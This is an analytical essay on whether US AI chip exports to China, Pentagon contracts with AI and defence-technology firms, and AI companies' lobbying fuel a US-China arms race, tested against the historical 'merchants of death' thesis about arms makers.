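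The rules score each chip by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it works with. From 2023, a score of 4,800 or more put a chip in the most restricted group, and a second group began at 2,400. BIS added a limit on performance per unit of area to stop buyers from getting around the rules by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that scored 2,368.

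In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. Until then, China had provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). That summer the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's data-centre chip sales to China were "essentially nil" in the quarter to October 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

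In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which scores nearly 16,000. The formal rule followed in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule capped shipments to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use and required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

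Approval to export chips does not mean that they were sold. Chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered December to May and included chips from both Nvidia and AMD. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reported from the same records that Nvidia could sell 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The records listed the orders as "not shipped".

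In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By then several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Another 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

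The $2.4 billion in Hopper sales came to roughly 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue forecast for that quarter. Nvidia had forecast about $108 billion, assuming no data-centre computing sales to China.

But licensed sales are only part of the trade. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies had also been renting time on American chips in other countries' data centres, which required no export to China.

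### The rules and bills of late 2026

BIS restricted the rentals in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that a Chinese-headquartered company will get access to more than 12 million points of computing power there, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H200s on the same scoring system. Exporters also need licences for certain shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

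BIS had previously advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. In announcing the new rule, BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this as a sign of disagreement among government agencies.

Congress was preparing to go further. In early December the leaders of both houses had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence act, though neither house had yet passed the final version. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what each would do:

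- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, after a period of negotiation with allies.

Eastland reports a minimum term of 18 months for the Blackwell ban, while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version of the bill that would make the ban permanent.

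A scandal gave new momentum to the bills, which had been in preparation for months. Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company already suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denied. Huang resigned, then returned 11 days later after Trump pressed the board to reinstate him. The episode gives some indication of how close the company and the president had become, but no evidence about how chip sales affect the race.

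### The case for selling and the case against

Nvidia argues that if Americans don't supply China, a Chinese company will, and will then compete with them everywhere else. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the nation "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also said that American customers should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than customers in any other country.

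Some officials came to a similar view. Huawei's AI chips improved significantly after the 2022 bans but still trailed Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the administration seems to have concluded that selling China an older chip could slow its push for self-sufficiency while still denying it the newest ones.

McGowan had made the first half of this argument for ICI in 1936, when he told the Royal Commission that customers he refused would build their own plants. The claim about influence is older. Grant found that arms firms were already making it to their governments before 1914. The Ottoman dreadnoughts are a useful test of that claim. In August 1914 Britain seized two battleships that its yards had nearly finished for the Ottoman navy, including the one Brazil had given up. The Ottomans' dependence on a foreign supplier had given Britain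 real leverage. But ordinary Ottomans had donated money for new ships, and the seizure caused fury. Germany, which was concluding an alliance with the Ottoman government at the time, sent two warships to replace them.

Chinese officials have restricted H200 imports to reduce their country's reliance on American technology, and reportedly worry that the chips contain hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Tom's Hardware relays a report that regulators considered requiring companies that wanted H200s to invest in Chinese chips as well. Under such a rule, sales of American chips would support China's own chip industry instead of displacing it, which would greatly weaken Nvidia's argument.

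Critics say the sales strengthen a rival that the United States may one day fight. "We are arming China", the Republican congressman Michael McCaul said in an interview quoted in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising profits for years at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The licensing records give this charge some support, because the Pentagon now lists Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese military companies.

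The merchants-of-death version of the charge adds that a stronger China frightens Americans into building more data centres filled with Nvidia's chips, so the company is paid twice. Boeing reasoned this way in a letter about Canton and Nanking. No comparable letter from Nvidia has come to light, and the company has less need to increase demand this way. By early 2026 its quarterly revenue was 73 per cent higher than a year before, even though RTTNews reported that it had not yet recorded any revenue from the H200s approved for China.

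If the critics are right that the chips matter greatly to China's armed forces, it is hard to explain why Beijing left 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. It may have decided that independence from foreign chips was worth a few years' delay, or it may be getting enough computing power in other ways.

### Why a chip is unlike a submarine

A company with 10,000 H200s can run a shopping site, train a chatbot or analyse satellite photographs for an army, and can switch between these uses within a day, whereas the Ottoman navy had only one use for a submarine. Counting chips is therefore a poor way to count arms. A licence for a civilian buyer also offers little reassurance, because it can't fix how the chips will be used in three years' time.

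Nvidia needs its government's permission to export these chips, whereas Nordenfelt could sell to both Greece and Turkey without it. BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell. British arms makers also needed licences in the 1930s, so the trade that the Royal Commission examined was closer to Nvidia's in this respect. Licensing shifts much of the responsibility for sales to the state. In less than five years the US government restricted the chips, licensed a weaker one, permitted a much stronger one and began closing the loopholes again. It also arranged to take a 15 per cent cut, later raised to 25 per cent. Huang is partly responsible for the H200 decision because he lobbied for it for months, but the administration he lobbied stood to collect the tariff.

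Supply also differs. Vickers had idle slipways in the 1920s, so a foreign order took nothing away from the Royal Navy. When American customers want more chips than they can get, a chip sold to China may be one that an American company goes without. BIS wrote its condition about American supply to prevent this. A sale that displaces an American one narrows the gap between the rivals without adding to their combined supply of chips, which might make the race more intense.

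### What would show that the sales speed up the race

The first question is whether the sales add to China's computing power. A company that receives 10,000 H200s and cancels an equivalent order with Huawei has gained little. Because Beijing let some shipments through and held others back, researchers could compare what the two groups of companies did next. Officials may have favoured the companies with the most urgent projects, which could bias the comparison, but it would still be better than a national total.

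A larger Chinese stock would then have to provoke an American response. The evidence would be budget requests, company plans or data-centre orders that cite China's gains from American chips and exceed earlier drafts. General alarm about Chinese AI isn't enough, because Chinese developers could cause it with domestic, smuggled or rented chips. Nvidia's growth in the quarters when it sold China almost nothing suggests that American demand doesn't depend much on these sales. The halt of November 2026 is another test. If the sales had been driving American purchases, plans for 2027 should shrink once China's supply is cut off, allowing for the delay in building data centres.

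The hardest part is comparing sales with a ban, which may also speed up the race. If the 2022 controls led China to build chip factories it would otherwise have put off, refusing to sell could leave it with more computing power by 2030 than selling would have. But China was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so the controls can't explain all of Huawei's progress since then. Comparing the production targets Chinese officials set before and after October 2022 would show how much the controls changed China's plans.

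## Contracts: AI companies as military suppliers

Nvidia, whose chip sales to China alarm Congress, also supplies the US armed forces. In May 2026, it and other companies agreed to put AI systems on the Defense Department's classified networks. A contract like this shows that a company will take military work, but testing the merchants-of-death thesis also requires knowing whether the armed forces wanted the product before anyone tried to sell it to them.

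### Four kinds of supplier

*Mapping the military AI industry*, an overview for policymakers and researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), sorts suppliers into four categories by business model. Al Jazeera presented the categories to a wider readership in an article that also ran in Grenada Chronicle as *The AI military complex* (2026).

| Type of supplier | Examples | Typical military work |
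|---|---|---|
| Traditional arms makers ("defence primes") | Lockheed Martin, RTX, BAE Systems | Adding AI to aircraft, sensors and weapons they already make |
| Defence-technology firms ("neoprimes") | Palantir, Anduril | Targeting software, drones, battlefield data systems |
| Large technology companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Cloud computing |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral | General-purpose AI models |

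These categories overlap. Google rents out computing power and also builds models, and in December 2024 OpenAI partnered with Anduril to work on defence against drones, according to Al Majalla's *Why the Pentagon is turning to AI startups*. But the distinction is useful because a company that depends on military orders has more to gain from a war scare than one that sells the same software to banks.

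Traditional arms makers are still by far the largest military suppliers. The top 100 had a record $679 billion in revenue from arms and military services in 2024, according to SIPRI (2025). Line of Defence Magazine's *Top 100 arms producers revenues surge as states rush to expand arsenals* attributes the increase to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, wider tensions and rising military budgets. That suggests firms were meeting demand, but we can't tell from the revenue total whether their lobbying helped raise those budgets.

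Their history also shows how much depends on the customer. In 1993 Pentagon officials invited industry executives to dinner and warned them that orders would fall. Over two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 firms to five, which now receive about a third of the Defense Department's annual contract obligations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Like the British shipbuilders after the Washington treaty, these companies could not prevent a cut that their main customer wanted. (Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, blames that dinner for separating the arms industry from commercial innovation, which is also a good sales argument for Palantir.)

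Much of what these firms now sell as AI is attached to something the armed forces were already buying. Lockheed Martin is testing a tool that helps F-35 pilots identify other aircraft, but governments committed to the jet decades ago. In July 2026 the British Ministry of Defence signed a 15-year, £2 billion contract with a consortium led by Raytheon UK to train 60,000 soldiers a year in the use of AI. The army would have had to train soldiers anyway, so the contract's full value is a poor measure of new demand.

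### The contracts of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The news site The Intercept sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and combat.

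The four agreements allowed the department to spend up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total, but did not oblige it to spend that much. No total for what it has paid has come to light. Spending can fall far below a contract's maximum, as in 2021, when the department cancelled a cloud-computing contract with Microsoft worth up to $10 billion before most of the work had begun.

Larger totals need the same caution. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed $53 billion of contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. The anthropologist Roberto González had reached a similar figure by adding up contract ceilings. If the estimate is his, the companies probably received much less.

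All four 2025 agreements set up a two-way exchange of information between the company and the department. Biddle reports that the department expected the companies to influence how it used their technology. A supplier in that position can suggest uses that no officer had thought of, and the next contract may then include them. Vickers had a similar advantage when the Admiralty relied on its managers for technical advice.

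Even so, the documents don't show that this happened. To tell, one would need to compare a list of what the department wanted from AI before July 2025 with what it ordered after a year of working with the companies' engineers. The redactions make that comparison harder.

The May 2026 agreements covered secret and top-secret networks. The Nation Thailand's *AI arms race heats up* names seven suppliers: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the newer Reflection AI. TRT World's *AI in warfare* counts eight, and the eighth was probably Oracle. Anthropic was absent because of a dispute with the department over restrictions on military use of its models.

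The department said it wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one. It also brought new suppliers onto its classified systems in less than three months, a process that had once taken 18 months or more. Both decisions suggest that the department was impatient to buy. But more competition can also mean more companies that need orders, as the Admiralty found with Coventry.

Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm that backs Reflection AI, one of the new suppliers. That connection makes it fair to ask why Reflection won a place, but the answer would not show whether the Pentagon bought more AI in total.

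There is better evidence that people inside the department wanted the tools. Some staff and contractors were reluctant to give up Anthropic's models even after the department ordered them to stop using them within six months. More than 1.3 million personnel used the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, in its first five months, though that count may include people who tried it once. Neither fact proves that the demand came first, since employees may come to want a tool only after they have been given it.

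An armed force that adopts such a system may find it hard to do without the supplier. Bruun and Bo (2026), in *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict*, point out that many AI products need constant monitoring and updates during use, and that some armed forces lack the expertise to manage them alone. A supplier can use this dependence to sell upgrades, but it can also refuse to help. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes how Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships in 2022 because Musk had decided not to activate SpaceX's Starlink service in the area. His decision did not serve the interest in more fighting that the merchants-of-death thesis attributes to military suppliers.

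### Palantir, Anduril and their European counterparts

The defence-technology firms are the closest match to Vickers or Electric Boat. Palantir, founded in 2003, makes software that combines large amounts of data for governments and companies. Anduril, founded in 2017 by Palmer Luckey and several partners, makes drones and other autonomous systems. Both have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*. In July 2026 NATO chose them, along with the French joint venture Athea, to supply a data platform for its air command.

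Palantir depends less on armed forces than its reputation suggests. According to Valori's *La guerra algoritmica è già un mercato*, $953 million of its $2.3 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from the US government, including civilian agencies. American commercial customers paid it $984 million, more than the government for the first time. Vickers-Armstrongs, by contrast, depended mainly on arms. But Palantir's US government revenue had grown by 96 per cent in a year, so the company still has good reason to care about military budgets.

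Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find possible targets in drone footage and satellite images, began in 2017 with Google among the contractors. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of its employees had protested, and the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, including Palantir. This was a small test of what happens when one company refuses military work. Google's refusal changed who did the work and did not end the programme, but it can't show what would have happened if every capable company had refused.

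The US Army's battlefield intelligence system is a similar case. The Army planned to have a new version built to order, and in 2016 Palantir sued it for failing to consider commercial products. A judge agreed with Palantir, which later won a share of the work. The lawsuit changed how the Army bought software, but the Army had already been planning to buy the system. In terms of the two-state model, Palantir took work that would otherwise have gone to another supplier.

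Anduril is a better candidate for creating demand, because it develops many products with its investors' money before any government has ordered them. In 2025 it announced a factory in Ohio that would cost about $1 billion. If the orders don't come, the factory will sit empty and Anduril will have the same motive Mulliner had to find a threat, though it could also fill the factory by winning orders that would otherwise go to Lockheed Martin.

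European firms have grown during the war in Ukraine. Chatham House names Germany's Helsing, which makes military AI and drones, and Finland's ICEYE, which operates radar satellites, among the newcomers hoping to benefit from higher defence spending. Helsing's founders started the company in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, so they were counting on demand that European governments had not yet shown. The invasion then persuaded those governments to rearm, without any involvement from software companies.

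### What venture capital changes

Venture capital funds expect most of the start-ups they back to fail, so they need a few to grow enormously, usually within about ten years. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that this business model affects what armed forces think they need. Start-ups have to promise a revolution in warfare to attract investors, then persuade governments that it is coming and that slow, careful procurement will leave them behind. On her account, armed forces gradually come to value speed and scale as the investors do.

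Anduril's valuation suggests how much pressure it is under to increase sales. In May 2026 it raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion. By its own account, its 2024 revenue was about $1 billion. Even at five times annual revenue, a generous multiple for an arms maker, that valuation would require sales of about $12 billion a year. The entire US budget request for AI and autonomous systems in 2026 was $13.4 billion, according to New Space Economy, a trade site. Anduril can sell abroad and sell other things, but its investors clearly expect governments to buy far more autonomous weapons than they do now.

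Such expectations have attracted heavy investment. Defence start-ups raised a record $49.1 billion in 2025, according to New Space Economy, though such totals depend heavily on which companies one counts. Open MIC's *Anthropic and Washington* identifies 32 privately held companies with generative AI that armed forces are using or could buy, and reports that more than 180 pension funds have invested in companies developing high-risk AI systems. Members of these funds may therefore have a small stake in military AI without knowing it.

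Several sources suggest that military technology suppliers influence government policy as well as fill orders. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that governments have changed their procurement to suit smaller, venture-funded companies. The Brennan Center adds that industry leaders are playing a larger part in policy on how the government buys, tests and oversees the technologies they sell. Valori's *IA militare e lobbying* summarises a SIPRI report that found defence start-ups promoting the idea that victory depends on their products. A related SIPRI essay, *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), warns that governments may lose the ability to tell technical advice from lobbying.

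But governments wanted military AI before most of the firms existed. The Pentagon's "Third Offset Strategy" of 2014 bet on AI three years before Anduril was founded. The state also helped create some of its suppliers. The CIA's venture fund, for example, was an early investor in Palantir. Schwarz's argument is therefore more convincing about how quickly and on what terms governments buy than about why they became interested. It would be stronger if someone could show that an army had rejected a weapon on its merits and then bought it because of the investors' campaign.

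Campaigners also object that the same investors own shares in companies on both sides. BlackRock and Vanguard, two giant asset managers, hold shares in American arms makers, in companies that are rearming Europe and in Chinese firms on the Pentagon's blacklist, according to Phenomenal World. They look like the two-sided supplier in the two-state model, except that they buy many of their shares because the companies are in a stock-market index. They also own shares in airlines, banks and shops, which would lose heavily in a war between the United States and China, so their interests are closer to those of the Rothschilds in 1914 than to Zaharoff's.

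### Suppliers to the Chinese armed forces

There is less evidence on Chinese suppliers, partly because China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), disclose less. In a 2021 study of the PLA's 2020 purchasing records, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that most of the AI suppliers they identified were private technology companies rather than large state-owned arms makers. China therefore has private firms that could profit from a race, even though the state owns most of its traditional arms industry.

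The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is a poor guide to which companies supply AI to the PLA. It includes Alibaba and Baidu, but also the carmakers BYD and NIO and the robot maker Unitree, according to Minval Politika's *Военный ИИ становится новой гонкой вооружений*, a Russian-language article based on Al Jazeera's reporting. A company can be listed for its ties to the Chinese state or its place in the country's industrial plans, so being on the list doesn't prove that it has sold AI to the PLA.

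Researchers connected with the PLA built ChatBIT, one of the best-known Chinese military models, from Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Meta made no sale and gained nothing from the PLA's interest, so it contributed to Chinese military AI without the motive that the thesis describes.

The orders seem to depend on the state. Revenue at Chinese arms makers fell in 2024 because the government postponed or cancelled large contracts after allegations of corruption, according to an AFP report carried by Space War. The companies could not prevent the cuts, even though China's rivalry with the United States had not eased. The allegations suggest that some suppliers had been paying to win orders, though perhaps only to get a larger share of the total.

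Minval Politika also reports a Pentagon estimate that China spends between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year on military AI, about as much as the United States. That is hard to reconcile with an American budget request of $13.4 billion, but the larger figure includes drones and other autonomous vehicles, so the two probably cover different things. Even without encouragement from companies, the Pentagon has a reason to overestimate China's spending, since a higher estimate would help it get money from Congress.

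Gupta argues that the United States and China can largely compel their technology companies to build what they need. This is plausible for China, and it would make a company's willingness to supply the PLA weak evidence that it is seeking profit. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that compulsion is harder in the United States. If Chinese firms are mostly following government orders while American firms can lobby for contracts, the pursuit of profit could expand the American side of the arms race, and China could still respond to that expansion.

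### The critics and the deterrence defence

In June 2026 the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the British campaign group Privacy International published a joint report on the AI arms business. Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* summarises the report's argument that technology giants and arms makers, once separate industries, are merging. The report also argues that AI leaves so little time between finding a target and attacking it that meaningful human control becomes impossible, and that civilian data centres have become both weapons and targets. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026 support the last point.

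Most of this criticizes a way of fighting and would apply equally to software from a state laboratory. But Palantir's software could also increase demand for weapons. According to Minval Politika, Al Jazeera reported that Maven identified about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. An army that finds targets this quickly may also use up its missiles quickly and have to order more, which would bring business to traditional arms makers even if Palantir never promoted missiles.

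William Hartung, a longtime critic of the American arms industry, accuses technology executives and their investors of encouraging a confrontational policy towards China and overselling their products, as earlier contractors oversold the electronic battlefield in Vietnam and missile defence in the 1980s. If he is right about the technology, the government may waste its money, but the race can still speed up. If a rival believes the companies' claims, it will respond to them, much as the Admiralty responded to the size of Krupp's workshops.

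The firms answer that better weapons prevent wars. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that democracies need superior military software to deter their enemies. Luckey has said that he wants to make America's allies so prickly that nobody will want to step on them. The firms thus go further than the old defence that someone else would meet the demand, by arguing that selling weapons does good.

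Karp's deterrence argument also answers only half of the thesis. Weapons might deter a war and still provoke a rival to buy more of them, so Karp and his critics could both be right. Governments have often expected to deter rivals without provoking them to arm, as Britain did with the Naval Defence Act and Tirpitz did with his fleet, but in both cases the rivals armed further.

How much a sale threatens a rival depends largely on the product. A system that shoots down drones protects its owner without threatening a neighbour very much, whereas a large stock of attack drones can serve an attacker or a defender. Software is harder to judge from outside, because a rival can't see what a targeting system can do and may assume the worst. Anduril sells both attack drones and defences against drones, so some of its products are better suited to deterrence than others.

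There is little direct evidence that these weapons have deterred anyone. China has not invaded Taiwan, for example, but the American navy, nuclear weapons and the difficulty of crossing the strait would all discourage an invasion even without Anduril's weapons. Ukraine's drones have helped it fight a much larger country, but most of them arrived after Russia invaded. To support the firms' claim, a historian would need records showing that a government called off or scaled down an attack because of weapons like these. Chinese and Russian planning papers might contain such a decision, but historians are unlikely to see them for a long time.

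## Public statements and lobbying: what AI companies tell governments about a race with China

AI companies have published much of what they tell Washington about China, including the requests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made in 2025. The Nye Committee needed subpoenas to learn how arms makers talked to governments. The AI companies knew that outsiders would read their requests, so these documents are better evidence of the companies' arguments than of their motives.

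### Eric Schmidt's warning of 2017

Eric Schmidt gave one of the best-known early versions of the argument in November 2017, when he was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, Schmidt (2017) said the Chinese would have caught up by 2020, would be "better than us" by 2025, and would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

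Schmidt was summarising a plan that the Chinese government had published that July. When asked for his own forecast, he said the American lead would last another five years, after which the two countries might be level. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented his summary as a prediction.

The summary also overstated the plan. The Chinese government aimed for some of its AI technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025, which is a much less ambitious goal than overtaking the United States.

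Schmidt wanted a national AI strategy, more research funding and easier immigration for computer scientists, including Iranians he hoped to hire for Google. He also wanted the armed forces to write AI into every procurement. He complained that contractors built what the military asked for, and "the military has not been asking for AI systems". That sounds like a seller trying to create demand. He told the audience he didn't care whether the country acted out of fear or from a position of leadership.

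But parts of the Pentagon were already interested in AI. Schmidt praised Project Maven, which the department had started that spring. Bob Work, the former deputy defense secretary behind the Third Offset Strategy of 2014, told the journalist Colin Clark that Schmidt was "absolutely right" to call for a national plan (*Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now*, 2017). Work had backed AI for three years, so he didn't need Google to persuade him.

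### The National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created a commission to advise on AI and national security. Schmidt chaired it from 2019 to 2021, with Work as his deputy. The other members included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz of Oracle; and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. All four companies hoped to sell computing services to the government. By contrast, the British committee that proposed rearmament in 1934 had no arms makers among its members.

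In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It recommended raising federal spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, subsidising chip factories and working with allies to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

Congress took some of this advice. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 cited the commission's recommendations, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of political statements. Congress also subsidised chip factories that year. But spending on civilian AI research stayed far below the recommended $32 billion, even though that money would have helped the companies by training the people they wanted to hire.

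The commission is therefore good evidence that companies had access, but weaker evidence that they changed the outcome. A chip shortage during the pandemic had given Congress another reason to subsidise factories. To isolate the companies' influence, we would need to see what the commission's staff and government members proposed before the executives commented on the drafts.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

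In February 2025 the White House asked for proposals for an AI Action Plan. President Trump had already set the goal by ordering that US policy should be to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, so companies had little need to introduce the idea of a race.

| Company | Main requests | How it used China |
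|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, help with financing, faster federal contracts | To support almost every request |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls, government testing of models, more electricity, faster federal procurement | Mainly to support chip controls, testing and security |
| Google | More electricity, looser rules for cloud exports, relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work | Sparingly, with more general talk of competition |
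| Meta | No export controls on open models, an executive order allowing training on copyrighted work | To defend open models |

OpenAI's submission used China as an argument most systematically. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote that American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year. He argued that such laws would help China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed that companies be protected from state rules on the safety of the most advanced models in return for voluntarily letting the federal government test their models. Lehane told reporters that the state rules were "not going to be anywhere near as good" as federal ones, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025).

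Lehane made his strongest claim about copyright. He wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also supported tax credits, loans, and government guarantees and purchase commitments for AI infrastructure. He suggested a national security waiver from environmental review for data centres. Security checks on software for federal agencies took 12 to 18 months, and he wanted to let agencies use AI tools about a year sooner.

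Anthropic (2025) asked the US government to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The rules at the time let buyers in many other countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could use such orders. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and proposed that the government look for every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it.

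Google's approach was milder. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), the sections on investment and government purchasing mention China only in a complaint about patents. Google objected that the existing export rules placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

Meta told the White House that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, were essential for beating China. It said that restricting their export would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard, in a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta has since kept its strongest model, Muse Spark, closed, which seems inconsistent with that argument, and used it to train smaller open models. When it released those in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg again argued that American developers faced disadvantages against Chinese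 rivals, including over training data, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

Companies thus cited the same rival to support different policies. Meyer (2025) noted in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that Anthropic wanted tighter chip rules, while Google disliked the existing ones. Anthropic buys computing power, so it loses little from a ban on sales to China, and the ban hinders some of its competitors. Google sells computing power around the world. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since Anthropic also wrote that the government should require companies like itself to test their models if evidence showed a critical danger.

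Writing for OpenAI in October 2025, Lehane (2025) said that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, a difference he called an "electron gap". He wanted the United States to build 100 gigawatts a year. He also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers, and to provide grants, loans and guarantees to manufacturers of electrical equipment and materials. OpenAI was planning more than $400 billion of data centres over three years, so it stood to gain a great deal from cheaper power and tax credits.

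### Lobbying and election money

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta's figure also covers subjects such as privacy and child safety, so much of it probably had nothing to do with China.

Larger sums have gone into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. (Totals that political groups announce can include pledges, which don't count as receipts in their election filings until the money arrives.)

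When Leading the Future started, it promised to oppose policies that would let China gain the upper hand in AI. Public First Action wants to preserve safeguards at home while keeping advanced chips from China. Donors who agree that China is a threat have therefore paid for opposing campaigns on regulation, so the spending totals are weak evidence of whether the companies have made the rivalry worse.

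### The race as an argument against regulation

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of a race brings the companies public money and protects them from regulation. Once politicians treat AI as a contest between nations, they can dismiss calls for accountability as attacks on the national interest. Eventually the companies may seem too strategically important for the government to let them fail.

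The group's best evidence is that the argument has been used to oppose a wide range of proposed laws, all of which large technology companies disliked. In 2018 Zuckerberg warned that privacy rules could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, also of Facebook, answered calls to break up technology companies by saying that China would not break up its own. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that new competition laws would help China, and their ties to the technology industry became public a week later.

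Platformer made a similar point about 2025, writing that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. A company can't have first requested a policy because of a threat that emerged later, though the threat might still make the request more reasonable.

But the AI Now Institute's timeline only shows who used the argument, so it can't tell us whether the argument worked. The 2022 privacy bill also stalled because legislators disagreed about overriding California's stronger law. The argument also hurts part of the industry. The AI Now Institute itself acknowledges that the same fear of China led to the chip controls that Nvidia opposed.

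Stopping a privacy law also doesn't by itself contribute to an arms race. Lighter regulation would have to let American companies develop militarily useful AI faster, and China would have to respond. That could happen without any extra orders from the Pentagon, which is one way AI companies could have more influence on a race than Vickers did.

### Beijing as an audience

China might respond to what AI companies tell Washington. Chinese leaders can read the companies' warnings too, Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, an article in the magazine Palladium. If Beijing believes the claim that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently, it has reason to do almost anything to catch up or, if it can't, to stop everyone else, perhaps by attacking Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. American officials would see these efforts as proof that the companies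 had been right.

In the two-state model, such talk could increase k, making each side react more strongly to the other. The companies would have less control over the effect than an arms salesman who chose what to tell each customer, because both governments hear the same speech.

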